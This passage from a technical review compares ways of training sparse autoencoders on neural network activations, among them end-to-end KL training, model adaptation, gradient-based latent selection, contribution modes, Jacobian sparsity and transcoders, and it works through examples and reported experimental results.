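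They also moved activations in the direction of the SAEs' reconstruction errors. For local SAEs, the effect was close to that of random directions with the same covariance as real activations. For both end-to-end variants, the effect stayed low until the perturbation reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. The low effect fits the quadratic formula, since end-to-end training shifts errors into directions to which the output is insensitive. The sharp rise shows that this insensitivity holds only for small enough errors.

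### A short fine-tune of a local SAE

Training on the output throughout may be unnecessary. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction error for 475 million tokens and then used both reconstruction error and KL divergence for the last 25 million. The loss in this final stage is

½ (‖x − x′‖² + α · KL), with α = ‖x − x′‖² / KL

Recomputing α for every batch keeps the two terms equally large, so nobody has to choose their relative weight by hand. The reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer ties x′ to x more directly than Braun's downstream term does. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL alone, the loss on held-out text was almost the same but the reconstructions were much worse, which confirms that quite different activations can produce nearly the same output.

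Across the experiments, the short fine-tune reduced the loss increase by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, with TopK SAEs of about 65,000 latents, it matched or beat training from the start on both terms when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active, but did worse with 20. It also took about half the time, and the saving can be far greater when several SAEs share one set of stored activations.

Other corrections achieved much of the same gain. Karvonen tried adding a low-rank linear map or a small MLP after the SAE, and making low-rank changes to the language model itself. The linear map and the MLP each gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning, but adding them to an already fine-tuned SAE helped little. Rank-2 changes to the SAE's own weights gave more than half of the improvement. Karvonen concludes that local SAEs share an error that is easy to correct.

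To see why such gains would not add up, suppose a later layer computes u = 3x₁ and an SAE returns only half of x₁. Doubling the SAE's output corrects u, and so does doubling the weight from 3 to 6. Either correction makes the other unnecessary, and neither requires a new feature in the dictionary. Braun and colleagues inferred from the higher loss of local SAEs that these SAEs learn features that are not the most important ones. Karvonen's results suggest that part of the difference in loss may have a simpler cause, at least in SAEs like the ones he tested.

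SAEBench, a set of tests that do not rely on the loss increase, gave mixed results. Some of its tests measure whether single latents track known concepts and whether an intervention can change one attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing its language. Fine-tuning improved ReLU SAEs on both but made them worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The changes were smaller and less consistent for TopK SAEs, which got better at removing the correlation but worse at changing single attributes.

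SAEs trained on both terms from the start did notably worse on several SAEBench tests, including feature absorption, despite a similar loss. We would expect this kind of gap if the Goodhart objection were right, but Karvonen offers two other explanations. One is that training through the model requires whole texts, so neighbouring tokens end up in the same batch, whereas local training can shuffle activations from many texts. Raising the batch size from 2 texts to 32 made little difference in a fine-tuning experiment, though much larger batches might still help. The other is that the benchmark may favour concepts that people find easy to separate, while the model's own features could be more entangled. In that case, a lower score would not show that a dictionary is less faithful to the model.

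### Adapting the model to the SAE

Another way to reduce the loss is to keep the SAE fixed and change the language model around it. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) insert a trained SAE and train small additions to the model's weight matrices. They replace Wx with Wx + ABx, where A and B are thin matrices whose product has low rank. Only A and B change during training, and the loss is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE in place.

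Adapting the model on 15 million training tokens reduced the loss increase from published SAEs on Gemma-2 models by 30% to 55%, leaving an increase of between 0.01 and 0.17. The reduction was greater in larger models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Most of the benefit came from adapting the layer right after the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, adapting that layer alone gave 88% of the reduction from adapting all later layers.

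Adapting the model to a local SAE was also much faster than plain end-to-end training. On Gemma-2-2B, a local SAE with an adapted model reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, the adapted model reached a loss of 2.70 in 70 hours, compared with 156 for the end-to-end SAE. But the end-to-end SAE eventually reached 2.67, which the adapted model never did, and Chen and colleagues note that their end-to-end runs may not have finished improving. Karvonen later found that fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting the whole model, and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

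Adaptation helped most when several SAEs were used at once, as researchers need to do to trace how latents in one layer affect those in another. Errors build up quickly in this case. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the model's cross-entropy loss from 7.83 to 2.78.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the adapted model was reaching its output through different computations by comparing its activations in the layers after the SAE with the original model's. Adaptation brought the two slightly closer together. The adapted model also did about as well as the original on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. These results are averages, though, and loss increased on 37% of individual tokens.

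The method's main limitation is that it changes the model under study, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may be unacceptable for some purposes. In the example above, raising the weight from 3 to 6 restores u, but a researcher who reads the new weight learns how the adapted network uses x₁, which differs from how the original uses it. The SAE also stays fixed, so its dictionary gains no new directions. Adaptation can produce a model that works well with an SAE and resembles the original, but the adapted model's lower loss is not evidence that the SAE's latents are the original model's features.

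### Llama-3.1-8B

Most comparisons of local and end-to-end SAEs use models with at most 2 billion parameters. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in runs of 18 to 144 million tokens. They trained one set of end-to-end SAEs with the KL divergence on the tokens whose activations were reconstructed, and another with the KL divergence on the tokens that followed. They scored how well short descriptions predicted each latent's activity and tested whether any single latent could identify a user attribute such as marital status.

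The description scores of both end-to-end versions stopped improving at around 72 million tokens, and with more training both became worse at covering user attributes. Local SAEs benefited much more from raising the number of active latents from 16 to 50. Huang and colleagues suggest that minimising the KL divergence captures the relevant information with few latents but may be too easy, leaving little error to learn from. The training run was short by the standards of SAE research, and readability is not the same as faithfulness, but the result still limits what one can conclude from GPT-2, where the variant with the downstream term lost no readability.

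The paper's own method departs further from the original network. An encoder passes 16 active latents per token to a second copy of the model, which has trainable low-rank additions and predicts the text that follows. Because this copy can learn new ways to use the latents, good predictions show that the latents contain useful information, but not that the original model uses it in the same way. The latents scored better than those of local SAEs trained on fewer than 36 million tokens, but local SAEs with 50 active latents scored higher when trained on more data.

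### When the reconstruction predicts better than the model

Preserving a model's predictions is a different goal from predicting text well. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they used the activation times its gradient to pick the layer that seemed to matter most to the prediction. With 64 active latents, replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction lowered its cross-entropy loss by 0.20, so it predicted the text better. The effect remained when they used the model's top prediction instead of the true next token to pick the layer.

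The researchers attribute the improvement to the SAE removing parts of the activation that do not help the prediction. But the changed model behaved less like the original, with a KL divergence of 495 on the paper's scale, compared with 109 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Fine-tuning only the decoder on reconstruction error and KL divergence reduced the divergence to 98 but raised the loss from 0.20 below the original model's to 0.07 above it.

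A decomposition has to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. The KL divergence penalises an SAE for correcting those mistakes, whereas training on the cross-entropy of the true next token would reward it.

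## What changes when gradients shape the sparse code?

End-to-end training is slow and lets the reconstruction drift far from the original activation. Gradients provide information about the later layers with less compute. Researchers have used them in an SAE's penalty, in its choice of active latents, and in the data it reconstructs.

### Representations and actions

In April 2024, Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that a feature is both a representation, present when the input has some property, and an action, which changes what the later layers compute. They argued that representations and actions should both be sparse, so that on any input few features are present and few influence the output. An ordinary SAE enforces sparsity only in the representations.

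Their proposal, attribution dictionary learning, adds two terms to the usual SAE loss:

‖x − x′‖² + λ‖y‖₁ + α‖y ⊙ Dᵀ∇L‖₁ + β|(x − x′) · ∇L|

Here ∇L is the gradient of the language model's loss at the activation x, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weights λ, α and β scale the penalties.

- The reconstruction error is the same as in an ordinary SAE.
- The activation sparsity penalty is also the usual one, the sum of the latents' values.
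- The attribution sparsity penalty adds up the absolute attributions of the latents, where each attribution is the latent's value times the slope of the loss along its direction.
- The unexplained attribution penalty is a first-order estimate of how much the model's loss changes when x′ replaces x.

The gradient ∇L does not depend on the SAE, so researchers can compute it once and store it with the activation. Multiplying it by Dᵀ gives the slope for every latent.

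Suppose the loss is u = 3x₁ + x₂², so its gradient at the earlier activation (2, 1, 5) is (3, 2, 0). Errors of 0.1 in x₁ and x₃ have the same squared size, 0.01, but the fourth term adds 0.3β for the error in x₁ and nothing for the error in x₃. This puts extra weight on reconstructing x₁ accurately. Leaving out x₃ still increases the reconstruction error, so the SAE's training loss, unlike a plain end-to-end loss, gives dataset features lower priority without making them worthless. Errors can also cancel in the fourth term. If x₁ is too low by 0.2 and x₂ is too high by 0.3, the estimated effects are 0.6 and −0.6, and the penalty is zero.

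The third term does less for sparsity than you would expect from its name. The attributions of all latents add up to the estimated effect of the whole reconstruction, apart from its offset. The sum of their absolute values, which the term penalises, is at least as large as the size of that total, and exceeds it only when some latents raise the loss and others lower it. One latent with an attribution of 10 therefore incurs the same penalty as ten latents with an attribution of 1 each.

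In the colour-and-shape example, the attribution penalty favours combinations. Suppose the gradient on a red square is (3, 0, −2, 0), so red raises the network's loss and square lowers it. Separate "red" and "square" latents have attributions of 3 and −2, for a penalty of 5. A single "red square" latent has an attribution of 1, because the two effects partly cancel. If the gradient is (3, 0, 2, 0) instead, the penalty is 5 for both dictionaries. The composed dictionary's attribution penalty is never higher than the factored dictionary's, and its activation penalty is lower. It therefore has the lower training loss for both networks, even though network A uses colour and shape separately.

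Olah and colleagues briefly tried their loss on a one-layer transformer. The resulting features seemed "about equally good" to their usual ones, but they did not consider the result decisive. A one-layer model has no later layers, so the trial provides little evidence about models with a lot of later computation. Bushnaq penalised the same kind of attribution in a project on decomposing weights, and found training sensitive to hyperparameters and generally painful. That optimisation involved much else, though, and Bushnaq cautioned against extrapolating from it to ordinary SAEs.

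Ordinary SAE latents may already influence a model's behavior more than the argument about actions implies. In the same set of updates, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported preliminary experiments on a four-layer transformer that set an active latent to zero or doubled it. The effect on the model's loss was considerably larger than chance would predict, and a method that uses gradients has to improve on that result.

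### Selecting latents by their estimated effect

The gradient SAE of Olmo and colleagues leaves the loss alone. They found that putting the language model's gradients into the SAE's loss tends to be unstable and expensive, which agrees with Bushnaq's experience. Their SAE trains on reconstruction error, like any TopK SAE, but has a different rule for choosing the k active latents. If z contains the latents' values before the selection, the SAE keeps the k latents with the highest scores in

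z + βz ⊙ |Dᵀ∇L|

The score of latent i is zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ · ∇L|), which is its value zᵢ times a factor that grows with the steepness of the loss along its direction dᵢ. When β = 0, the model is an ordinary TopK SAE.

Suppose k = 1, two latents have the values 3 and 2, and the slopes along their directions have absolute values of 0.1 and 0.4. With β = 10, the scores are 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 and 2 × (1 + 4) = 10, so the second latent is selected, whereas plain TopK would keep the first. The order switches at β = 2, where both scores are 3.6. The selected latent keeps its original value of 2 in the reconstruction because the gradient affects only the selection.

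Over many activations, this selection also changes the dictionary. A latent that isn't selected for an activation gets no training update from it, so latents with large estimated effects are updated more often, and the decoder has to learn to reconstruct activations from them.

Olmo and colleagues used β = 10⁵, a large value that compensates for very small slopes. The slope of the loss along the latents they sampled averaged between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the factor in the score averaged between 3 and 4. Larger values of β made both the reconstruction and the model's loss worse.

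When the model confidently predicts the right token, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so all factors in the formula are close to 1 and the selection is nearly the same as in plain TopK. The gradient therefore affects the selection most on tokens that the model predicts badly. An entry that the later layers don't use, such as x₃, can still be selected if its value is large. With the entries of (2, 1, 5) as latents, slopes (3, 2, 0) and β = 1, the scores are 8, 3 and 5, so x₃ drops from first place to second but still ranks above x₂, which the later layers do use.

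Olmo and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, training each SAE on about 14 million tokens, roughly a thirtieth of what Braun and colleagues used. Gradient and TopK SAEs had similar reconstruction errors. At equal L0, the gradient SAE increased the loss slightly less than the TopK SAE did, particularly when many latents were active, and it benefited more from a wider dictionary. The gradient SAE also increased the loss less in the larger versions of GPT-2.

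The gradient SAE had fewer dead latents than TopK, though an end-to-end SAE generally had the fewest:

| L0 | Gradient SAE | TopK | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 71% | 81% | 68% |
| 32 | 34% | 43% | 29% |
| 64 | 19% | 26% | 16% |

These percentages are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because Olmo and colleagues counted a latent as dead after only five inactive batches in a row.

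The improvement in loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection rule and the loss increase both depend on the token that came next in the text. The SAE keeps the latents with the largest estimated effects on that token's loss, so the errors it leaves tend to have little effect on that loss. The KL divergence from the model's original predictions would be a more independent measure. Applying gradient selection to an ordinary TopK dictionary after training would also help separate the benefit of a better dictionary from the benefit of using more information to choose latents.

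Using gradients changed how often latents were active and how similar their directions were. At L0 = 32, the median latent of the gradient SAE was active on 0.24% of tokens, compared with 0.43% for TopK and 1.10% for end-to-end, although the gradient SAE also had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens. Its latents pointed in more similar directions, and the most similar ones lay where the loss was steepest, with an average slope of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the least similar. In TopK these averages were closer, at 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁵.

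This clustering could improve the dictionary. In the earlier example of a curve in ten dimensions, the network represented a few important stretches more finely than the SAE did, and gradients could show where those stretches are. But the clustering could also be ordinary feature splitting, and Olmo and colleagues leave this open. In a blind test, three people examined 32 latents per SAE and judged whether each had a single meaning. They rated gradient and TopK SAEs about equally interpretable, and end-to-end SAEs slightly lower.

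### Steering towards a latent's own tokens

In a steering test, Olmo and colleagues first associated each latent with a set of tokens. They multiplied the latent's direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream into one logit per token at the end of a transformer, and took the tokens with the highest values. This skipped all the layers in between. Then they added the direction to activations from arbitrary texts and measured how much probability the associated tokens gained.

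On average, the gain was more than five times as large for the gradient SAE as for TopK. Other tokens gained less, though this partly follows from the first result, because probabilities add up to one. The pushes were large. One comparison used a push of length 50, while two real activations at the previous layer are about 82 apart on average.

That comparison covered 1,000 latents from each SAE. The strongest latents were about equally strong in both, but fewer of the gradient SAE's latents failed to affect their associated tokens. Olmo and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradient SAE finds more naturally influential latents, because a method that merely exploited the measure might have produced unnaturally strong ones.

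There is a less favourable reading. If you ignore the layers in between and the rescaling by LayerNorm, the gradient of the loss is

∇L ≈ Σ pₜuₜ − uₙ

where uₜ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of token t, pₜ is that token's predicted probability, and n is the token that came next. A latent whose direction resembles uₙ has a steep slope, so the gradient SAE tends to select it. The same resemblance makes n one of the latent's associated tokens, and pushing along the latent then raises n's probability. Selection and test both reward latents that write directly to the output. A latent that works through later layers, for example by helping an attention head find a name, could matter just as much to the model and fail the test because its associated tokens are unrelated to its effect.

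*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) provides evidence about how common such latents are. The study used published SAEs to examine 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and gave each latent two scores based on its 20 associated tokens. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how likely the highest-ranked of the 20 becomes when the latent is strongly amplified after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

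Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. A latent in layer 8 of one model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was near zero. Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing a text that ended in "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and it steered the model to write fluently about hair. In general, latents in the first half of the network had high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and those in between were low on both.

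Layer 7 of GPT-2 small is a little past the middle of the network. If the pattern carries over from Gemma, many latents in this layer neither detect particular words nor directly promote them, so a test based on associated tokens is a poor measure of what they do. The gradient SAE could score five times higher by containing more latents that directly promote particular words, without being closer to the model's full set of features.

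Discarding some of an ordinary SAE's latents can also improve steering, without any change to the dictionary. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues kept only latents with high output scores and report results two to three times better than those published earlier for SAEs. Some of that gain came from other differences in how they steered. In their own experiments, the best filter raised the steering score from 0.293 without filtering to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

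### When the next token is unknown

The gradient SAE needs the loss to decide which latents are active, and the loss depends on the next token. That token isn't known while a model is generating text. Even on existing text, where it is known, the extra information causes a conceptual problem.

In most language models, the activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Two texts that are identical up to there have the same activation, but the gradient SAE can give them different codes if they continue differently. In the example with values 3 and 2, suppose that another continuation gives both latents a slope of 0.1. The scores become 6 and 4, and the first latent is selected instead of the second. The latents then no longer describe what the activation contains, because they also depend on the continuation, which the network did not have when it computed the activation.

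You could run the trained SAE with plain TopK, but its encoder and decoder were trained with a different selection. You could also average the slopes over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, but this takes many more backward passes. Estimating the slopes from only the model's most probable next token takes less compute, and Zeng and colleagues did this in one version of ScopeSAE. Unlike plain TopK, both estimates require part of a forward pass and at least one backward pass for each activation. Olmo and colleagues list this as a limitation, though it made little difference to the compute they needed for training on GPT-2.

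In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the model's generated answer in place of the unknown token. Their method, GradSAE, has a confusingly similar name but trains nothing. It ranks an existing SAE's latents by value times gradient with respect to that answer, averaged over the input. They tested it on Gemma-2-9B with questions about short passages, keeping only those the model answered correctly. Setting the ten latents with the highest average values to zero left 91.8% of the answers exactly right, compared with 51.2% for GradSAE's top ten. Removing latents from the bottom of either ranking had almost no effect.

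This confirms that the most active latents are often not those that most affect the output, which is the premise of the gradient SAE. But it also shows that gradients can identify the important latents of an activation-only dictionary after training. Choosing latents by influence alone was not enough for good steering. When Shu and colleagues replaced a question's ten most influential latents with those from another question about the same passage, the model gave the other question's exact answer in only 8.0% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they ranked latents by value.

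Another way to avoid needing gradients when using a trained SAE is to use them only between training runs. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) start from a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small part of its dictionary and then with larger and larger parts. This encourages the smallest part to learn general features. After each run, they score each latent in that part by multiplying its value by the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to it. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, freeze the encoder directions of these latents, and start a new run with everything else reset.

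After seven runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents out of about 65,000 had survived both of the last two selections. New SAEs built around this core did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench tests. In the main comparison, the sparsity limit does not apply to the core, so the new SAEs can have more active latents than the baselines. Once trained, they compute their latents from the activation alone, as ordinary SAEs do.

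The scoring rule disadvantages rare features. Each latent's score is the 99th percentile of its attributions over the sampled tokens, so a latent active on fewer than 1% of them scores zero, however strongly it affects the output. In Olmo's TopK and gradient SAEs, more than half of the latents were that rare. The surviving core therefore consists of directions that are often important, and each run has to relearn everything else.

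### Sparse codes for contributions

Melander and Alaoui's method, CODEC, trains the SAE on the neurons' contributions to the output instead of their activations. If a neuron is highly active but has no effect on the output, its contribution is zero, so representing its activity would not lower the SAE's reconstruction loss.

For image networks, Melander and Alaoui use the logit of the network's top-ranked class as the target, so they don't need the correct label and avoid the problem of the unknown next token. They use integrated gradients with ten steps to compute how much each unit in a layer contributes to this logit. Each layer is made up of channels, and a channel responds to the same pattern at every position in the image. Summing a channel's contributions over all positions gives one number per channel, and so one vector per image. The SAE then decomposes these vectors into modes,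 which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together. This step uses only the positive contributions, so channels that lower the target do not appear in any mode.

CODEC can correctly decompose both networks in the colour-and-shape example. With a baseline of zero, the contributions to network B's output are (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) on a red square and zero on all other objects, so the SAE needs only one mode, "red square". For network A, the contributions to the colour output are (1, 0, 0, 0) on every red object, and those to the shape output are (0, 0, 1, 0) on every square. An SAE trained on both sets of contributions finds "red" and "square" as separate modes.

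This depends on treating A's outputs as separate targets. If the target were their sum, a red square's contributions would be (1, 0, 1, 0), and the sparsity penalty could again favour a mode for the combination. In practice, Melander and Alaoui use one target per input because computing contributions to every output separately would produce far too much data.

Contributions do not solve the problem of directions left over from computing a function. In the network that approximates x² with three neurons, the contributions are (1, 0, 0) at x = 1, (2, 2, 0) at x = 2 and (3, 4, 2) at x = 3. The later computation uses only the sum, but the SAE has to reproduce the whole vector. Since the vectors point in different directions, the SAE may use several modes for a quantity that the network uses as a single number.

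The method also depends on the choice of axes, because it multiplies activations and gradients entry by entry. This matters less for the channels of an image network than for the residual stream of a transformer, whose axes are arbitrary.

### Image networks and the retina

Melander and Alaoui applied CODEC to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using 50,000 images from 1,000 classes. The SAE reconstructed contributions about as well as a similar SAE reconstructed activations, explaining 85% of the variance compared with 84%. In the middle layers, more of the contribution modes than of the activation modes corresponded to an image class, even though neither SAE was given class labels.

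One experiment tested the modes by removing channels from the network. For the class "black widow", it removed the 2% of channels with the largest weights in the two modes that correlated best with the class. The network lost much of its ability to recognise black widows but recognised other classes about as well as before. With only those channels kept, it could recognise black widows but little else. Across all 1,000 classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes.

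Modes built from contributions to the top class are predictably good at disrupting classification. But the results don't depend on the accuracy of the gradient estimates, because removing a channel tests its effect directly. They show that the SAE trained on activations had missed groups of necessary channels or had mixed them with unnecessary ones.

The difference between representing a class and acting on it was clearer in ViT-B, a vision transformer. Activation modes correlated better with the classes than contribution modes did, so they would score higher on the many SAE evaluations that measure how well features match known concepts. But contribution modes were better for finding which channels to remove. In the residual stream in the second half of the network, removing the channels of the activation mode that best matched a class hurt other classes more than the class itself.

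Melander and Alaoui suggest that some of these channels carry information about a class to suppress it, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to a pattern and inhibit the response to it. Such a channel is active on the same images as one that supports the class, so activations can't distinguish the two, but their contributions have opposite signs. The test was small, with ten images per class and sixty class choices per layer, and the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50, so the explanation needs more evidence than the basic finding does.

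The retina experiments used a small network trained to predict how ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, respond to natural scenes. It has eight channels in each of its first two layers. This network has no equivalent of a top class, so the target was the surprisal of the cells' joint response, −log₂ P, where P is the probability of that response. A positive contribution makes the response less probable.

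Different modes drove the cells at different times. Melander and Alaoui then looked at each cell's instantaneous receptive field, which is the gradient of its response with respect to the image at that moment. A single mode produced similar receptive fields in several cells. When several modes were active together, the receptive field changed with the combination, from the familiar centre with an opposing surround to stripes or textures. These changes depend on how the channels' effects combine, so a list of active channels would not have explained them. The network's channels correlate strongly with recordings of real neurons inside the retina, so the modes give biologists testable predictions about which of those neurons act together.

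CODEC leaves out much of what a full decomposition would include. Its code reconstructs contributions, which cannot replace the activation in the network, so measures such as the loss increase do not apply. It also relates each layer directly to the output and does not show how the modes in one layer produce those in the next.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on language models. Melander and Alaoui computed contributions for Gemma-3n, a model with 5.4 billion parameters, but left training an SAE on them to future work. With the entropy of the model's predictions as the target, computing contributions for a 128-token input took about 8 seconds with integrated gradients and 0.7 seconds with activation times gradient. At those speeds, the 14 million tokens that Olmo and colleagues used for GPT-2 would take about ten days with integrated gradients and about 22 hours with activation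 times gradient.

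## Can features be chosen so that layers interact sparsely?

Two sparse dictionaries can still have dense connections between them. Suppose 32 latents are active before an MLP and 32 after it. If every later latent depends on every earlier one, there are 1,024 connections to explain for a single token. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares this to source code, where a programmer can follow a function with five arguments but not one with 32,000, even if every argument has a clear name.

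Training each dictionary separately does not prevent dense interactions between layers. Let s₁ and s₂ be two latents before an MLP, with s₁ always larger, and let the MLP output y = (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂). An output dictionary with one latent along each axis reconstructs y exactly with two active latents, each of which depends on both s₁ and s₂. A dictionary with latents along (1, 1) and (1, −1) also reconstructs y exactly with two active latents, but the first depends only on s₁ and the second only on s₂. The training objective of a TopK SAE with k = 2 does not favor the second dictionary over the first.

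An explanation of a computation needs both few active parts and few connections between them. The Local Interaction Basis, an earlier method that looked for sparse interactions, gives each feature exactly one connection to the next layer if the network is linear. But its features are not sparse, and in GPT-2 they were no easier to interpret than principal components.

### A pair of autoencoders around an MLP

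Farnik and colleagues train two TopK SAEs together, one on the MLP's input x and one on its output y. For each token, the method works as follows:

1. The first SAE encodes x as latents s and reconstructs it as x′. The second encodes y as latents t and reconstructs it as y′.
2. A function from s to t links the two codes. It decodes s, runs the MLP on the result and encodes the MLP's output with the second SAE.
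3. The Jacobian J of this function has an entry Jᵢⱼ for each pair of latents, which is how fast output latent i changes when input latent j changes slightly.
4. Training lowers both reconstruction errors and the sum of the absolute values of these entries:

‖x − x′‖² + ‖y − y′‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Setting λ = 0 gives two ordinary SAEs. In the example above, the four entries of J for the dictionary along the axes are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so their absolute values add up to 4. The other dictionary has two entries of √2 and two of zero, which add up to about 2.83, so its penalty is lower. Fixing the decoder columns at length one stops the SAEs from lowering the penalty just by rescaling their latents.

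The full Jacobian would be far too large to compute. With 32,000 latents on each side, it has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But only k latents are active on each side. Farnik and colleagues apply the TopK selection to s once more before decoding it. This leaves the values unchanged but sets the derivative with respect to every inactive latent to zero. At most k² entries per token can then be nonzero, or 1,024 for k = 32.

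They also derived a formula for these entries, so they don't need a separate backward pass for each output latent. If the MLP computes W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, the part of the Jacobian that matters is

J = E W₂ diag(φ′) W₁ D

where E contains the k active rows of the second SAE's encoder, D contains the k active columns of the first SAE's decoder, and φ′ contains the slopes of the MLP's neurons. This takes three matrix multiplications and a few cheaper operations. On Pythia-70M, training a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the cost of training two SAEs.

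### Sparsity, reconstruction and random networks

The main experiments used an MLP in layer 15 of Pythia-410M, with k = 32 and 300 million training tokens. Farnik and colleagues measured sparsity by the share of the k² entries above small thresholds such as 0.01, which was far lower for Jacobian SAEs than for ordinary ones. A penalty on absolute values could have lowered that share by shrinking all entries equally, so they also compared measures that depend mostly on the largest entries. Those measures changed much less, so most of the effect was real sparsity.

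With λ around 0.5, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well than ordinary SAEs, and automated interpretability scores were about the same. Reconstruction and predictions both got worse at high values of λ, almost entirely because of the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues do not know why. They judged predictions on the scale where setting the activation to zero scores 0%, which tends to make declines look small.

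They repeated the experiment on a transformer with randomly reset weights. This is a useful control because Heap and colleagues had found that ordinary SAEs get roughly equal interpretability scores on random and trained transformers. The Jacobian was much sparser in the trained network, and the penalty improved sparsity more there. Ordinary SAEs showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Sparse connections therefore reflect something the network learned, but this comparison of whole dictionaries does not show which latents match the network's features.

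In one of the 32 strongest connections, the input and output latents were both active on words such as "didn" and "couldn" just before "'t". A strong connection may therefore pass on information that was already in the input rather than compute a new feature. Farnik and colleagues say that interpreting these pairs is subtle and leave the problem open.

### How linear the MLP becomes

A Jacobian entry near zero means only that a small change has no effect. To see whether larger changes behave the same way, Farnik and colleagues varied one input latent, kept the others fixed and recorded one output latent. Of 10,000 such relations, 88% were linear over the range they tested. Another 10% were zero up to a threshold, where they jumped, and linear beyond it. The remaining 2% had some other shape. Jacobian SAEs had more linear relations than ordinary SAEs, so the penalty also seems to select for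 linearity.

They also lowered input latents by 1, a large change given a median value of 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the size of the Jacobian entry nearly matched the size of the change in the output latent. But most entries are close to zero, so many of these matches are correct predictions of little change. In the typical failure, the output latent switched off even though the Jacobian entry was near zero.

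The slope between two latents can still depend on which other latents are active, so these results do not make the MLP one fixed linear map. In Pythia-410M, the average connection had a strength of 0.0019 and a standard deviation across tokens of about 0.0007, which is moderate variation. Half of the pairs were active together on six tokens or fewer, which is little data for judging how stable their connections are.

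The penalty also counts connections per token, which can favour features that represent combinations. In the colour-and-shape example, network A outputs colour and shape separately. For a red square, factored dictionaries on both sides need two connections, one from "red" to the colour output and one from "square" to the shape output. Composed dictionaries need only one, from "red square" before the layer to "red square" after it. But covering all combinations of ten colours and ten shapes takes 100 connections with composed dictionaries and only 20 with factored ones. A different penalty, on the number of distinct connections over the whole dataset, would therefore favour the factored dictionaries.

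Jacobian SAEs help more with an unused entry such as x₃. The first SAE must still reconstruct x₃, but the latents that represent it would have no connections to the MLP's output. A researcher could then see that this MLP ignores x₃, though a later layer might use it. So far the method covers one MLP at a time, and Farnik and colleagues implemented it only for the kind of MLP in GPT-2, whereas most recent language models use gated MLPs.

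### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces the MLP instead of linking two dictionaries around it. It has a single wide layer of latents, computes z = ReLU(Ex + b) from the MLP's input, and predicts the MLP's output as Dz + c. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it with the loss

‖MLP(x) − (Dz + c)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This differs from the SAE loss only in the target. Training needs the MLP's inputs and outputs but no gradients through the MLP. Transcoders fall between activation-only and gradient-informed methods, since they use activations from two places and learn how one predicts the other. Crosscoders also fall between the two, since they use one shared set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers.

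The main advantage of transcoders is that connections between layers become easier to read. Between two SAE latents on either side of an MLP, the slope passes through many neurons and changes with the input. A test on one text could show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but not whether English surnames would activate it too. If transcoders replace the MLPs, latent i in one layer contributes

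zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

directly to latent j in a later layer, where dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes and eⱼ is the direction that latent j reads. Only zᵢ depends on the text. The dot product is fixed, so it describes the connection on all inputs. Effects that pass through attention need an additional factor that does depend on the text.

The same approach can identify what a latent represents without any example texts. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the token embeddings of GPT-2 small by the direction that one first-layer latent reads. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent represents Eastern European surnames. But nothing in the loss pushes the dot products towards zero. Any one text has few connections because few latents are active, but the full set of connections in the weights may be dense.

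In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder latents interpretable, and 38 of 50 from an SAE on the MLP's input. The samples are too small to establish a difference in interpretability. Sixteen of the interpretable SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six for the transcoder. The researchers also found that, on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse as SAEs and preserved the model's predictions at least as well.

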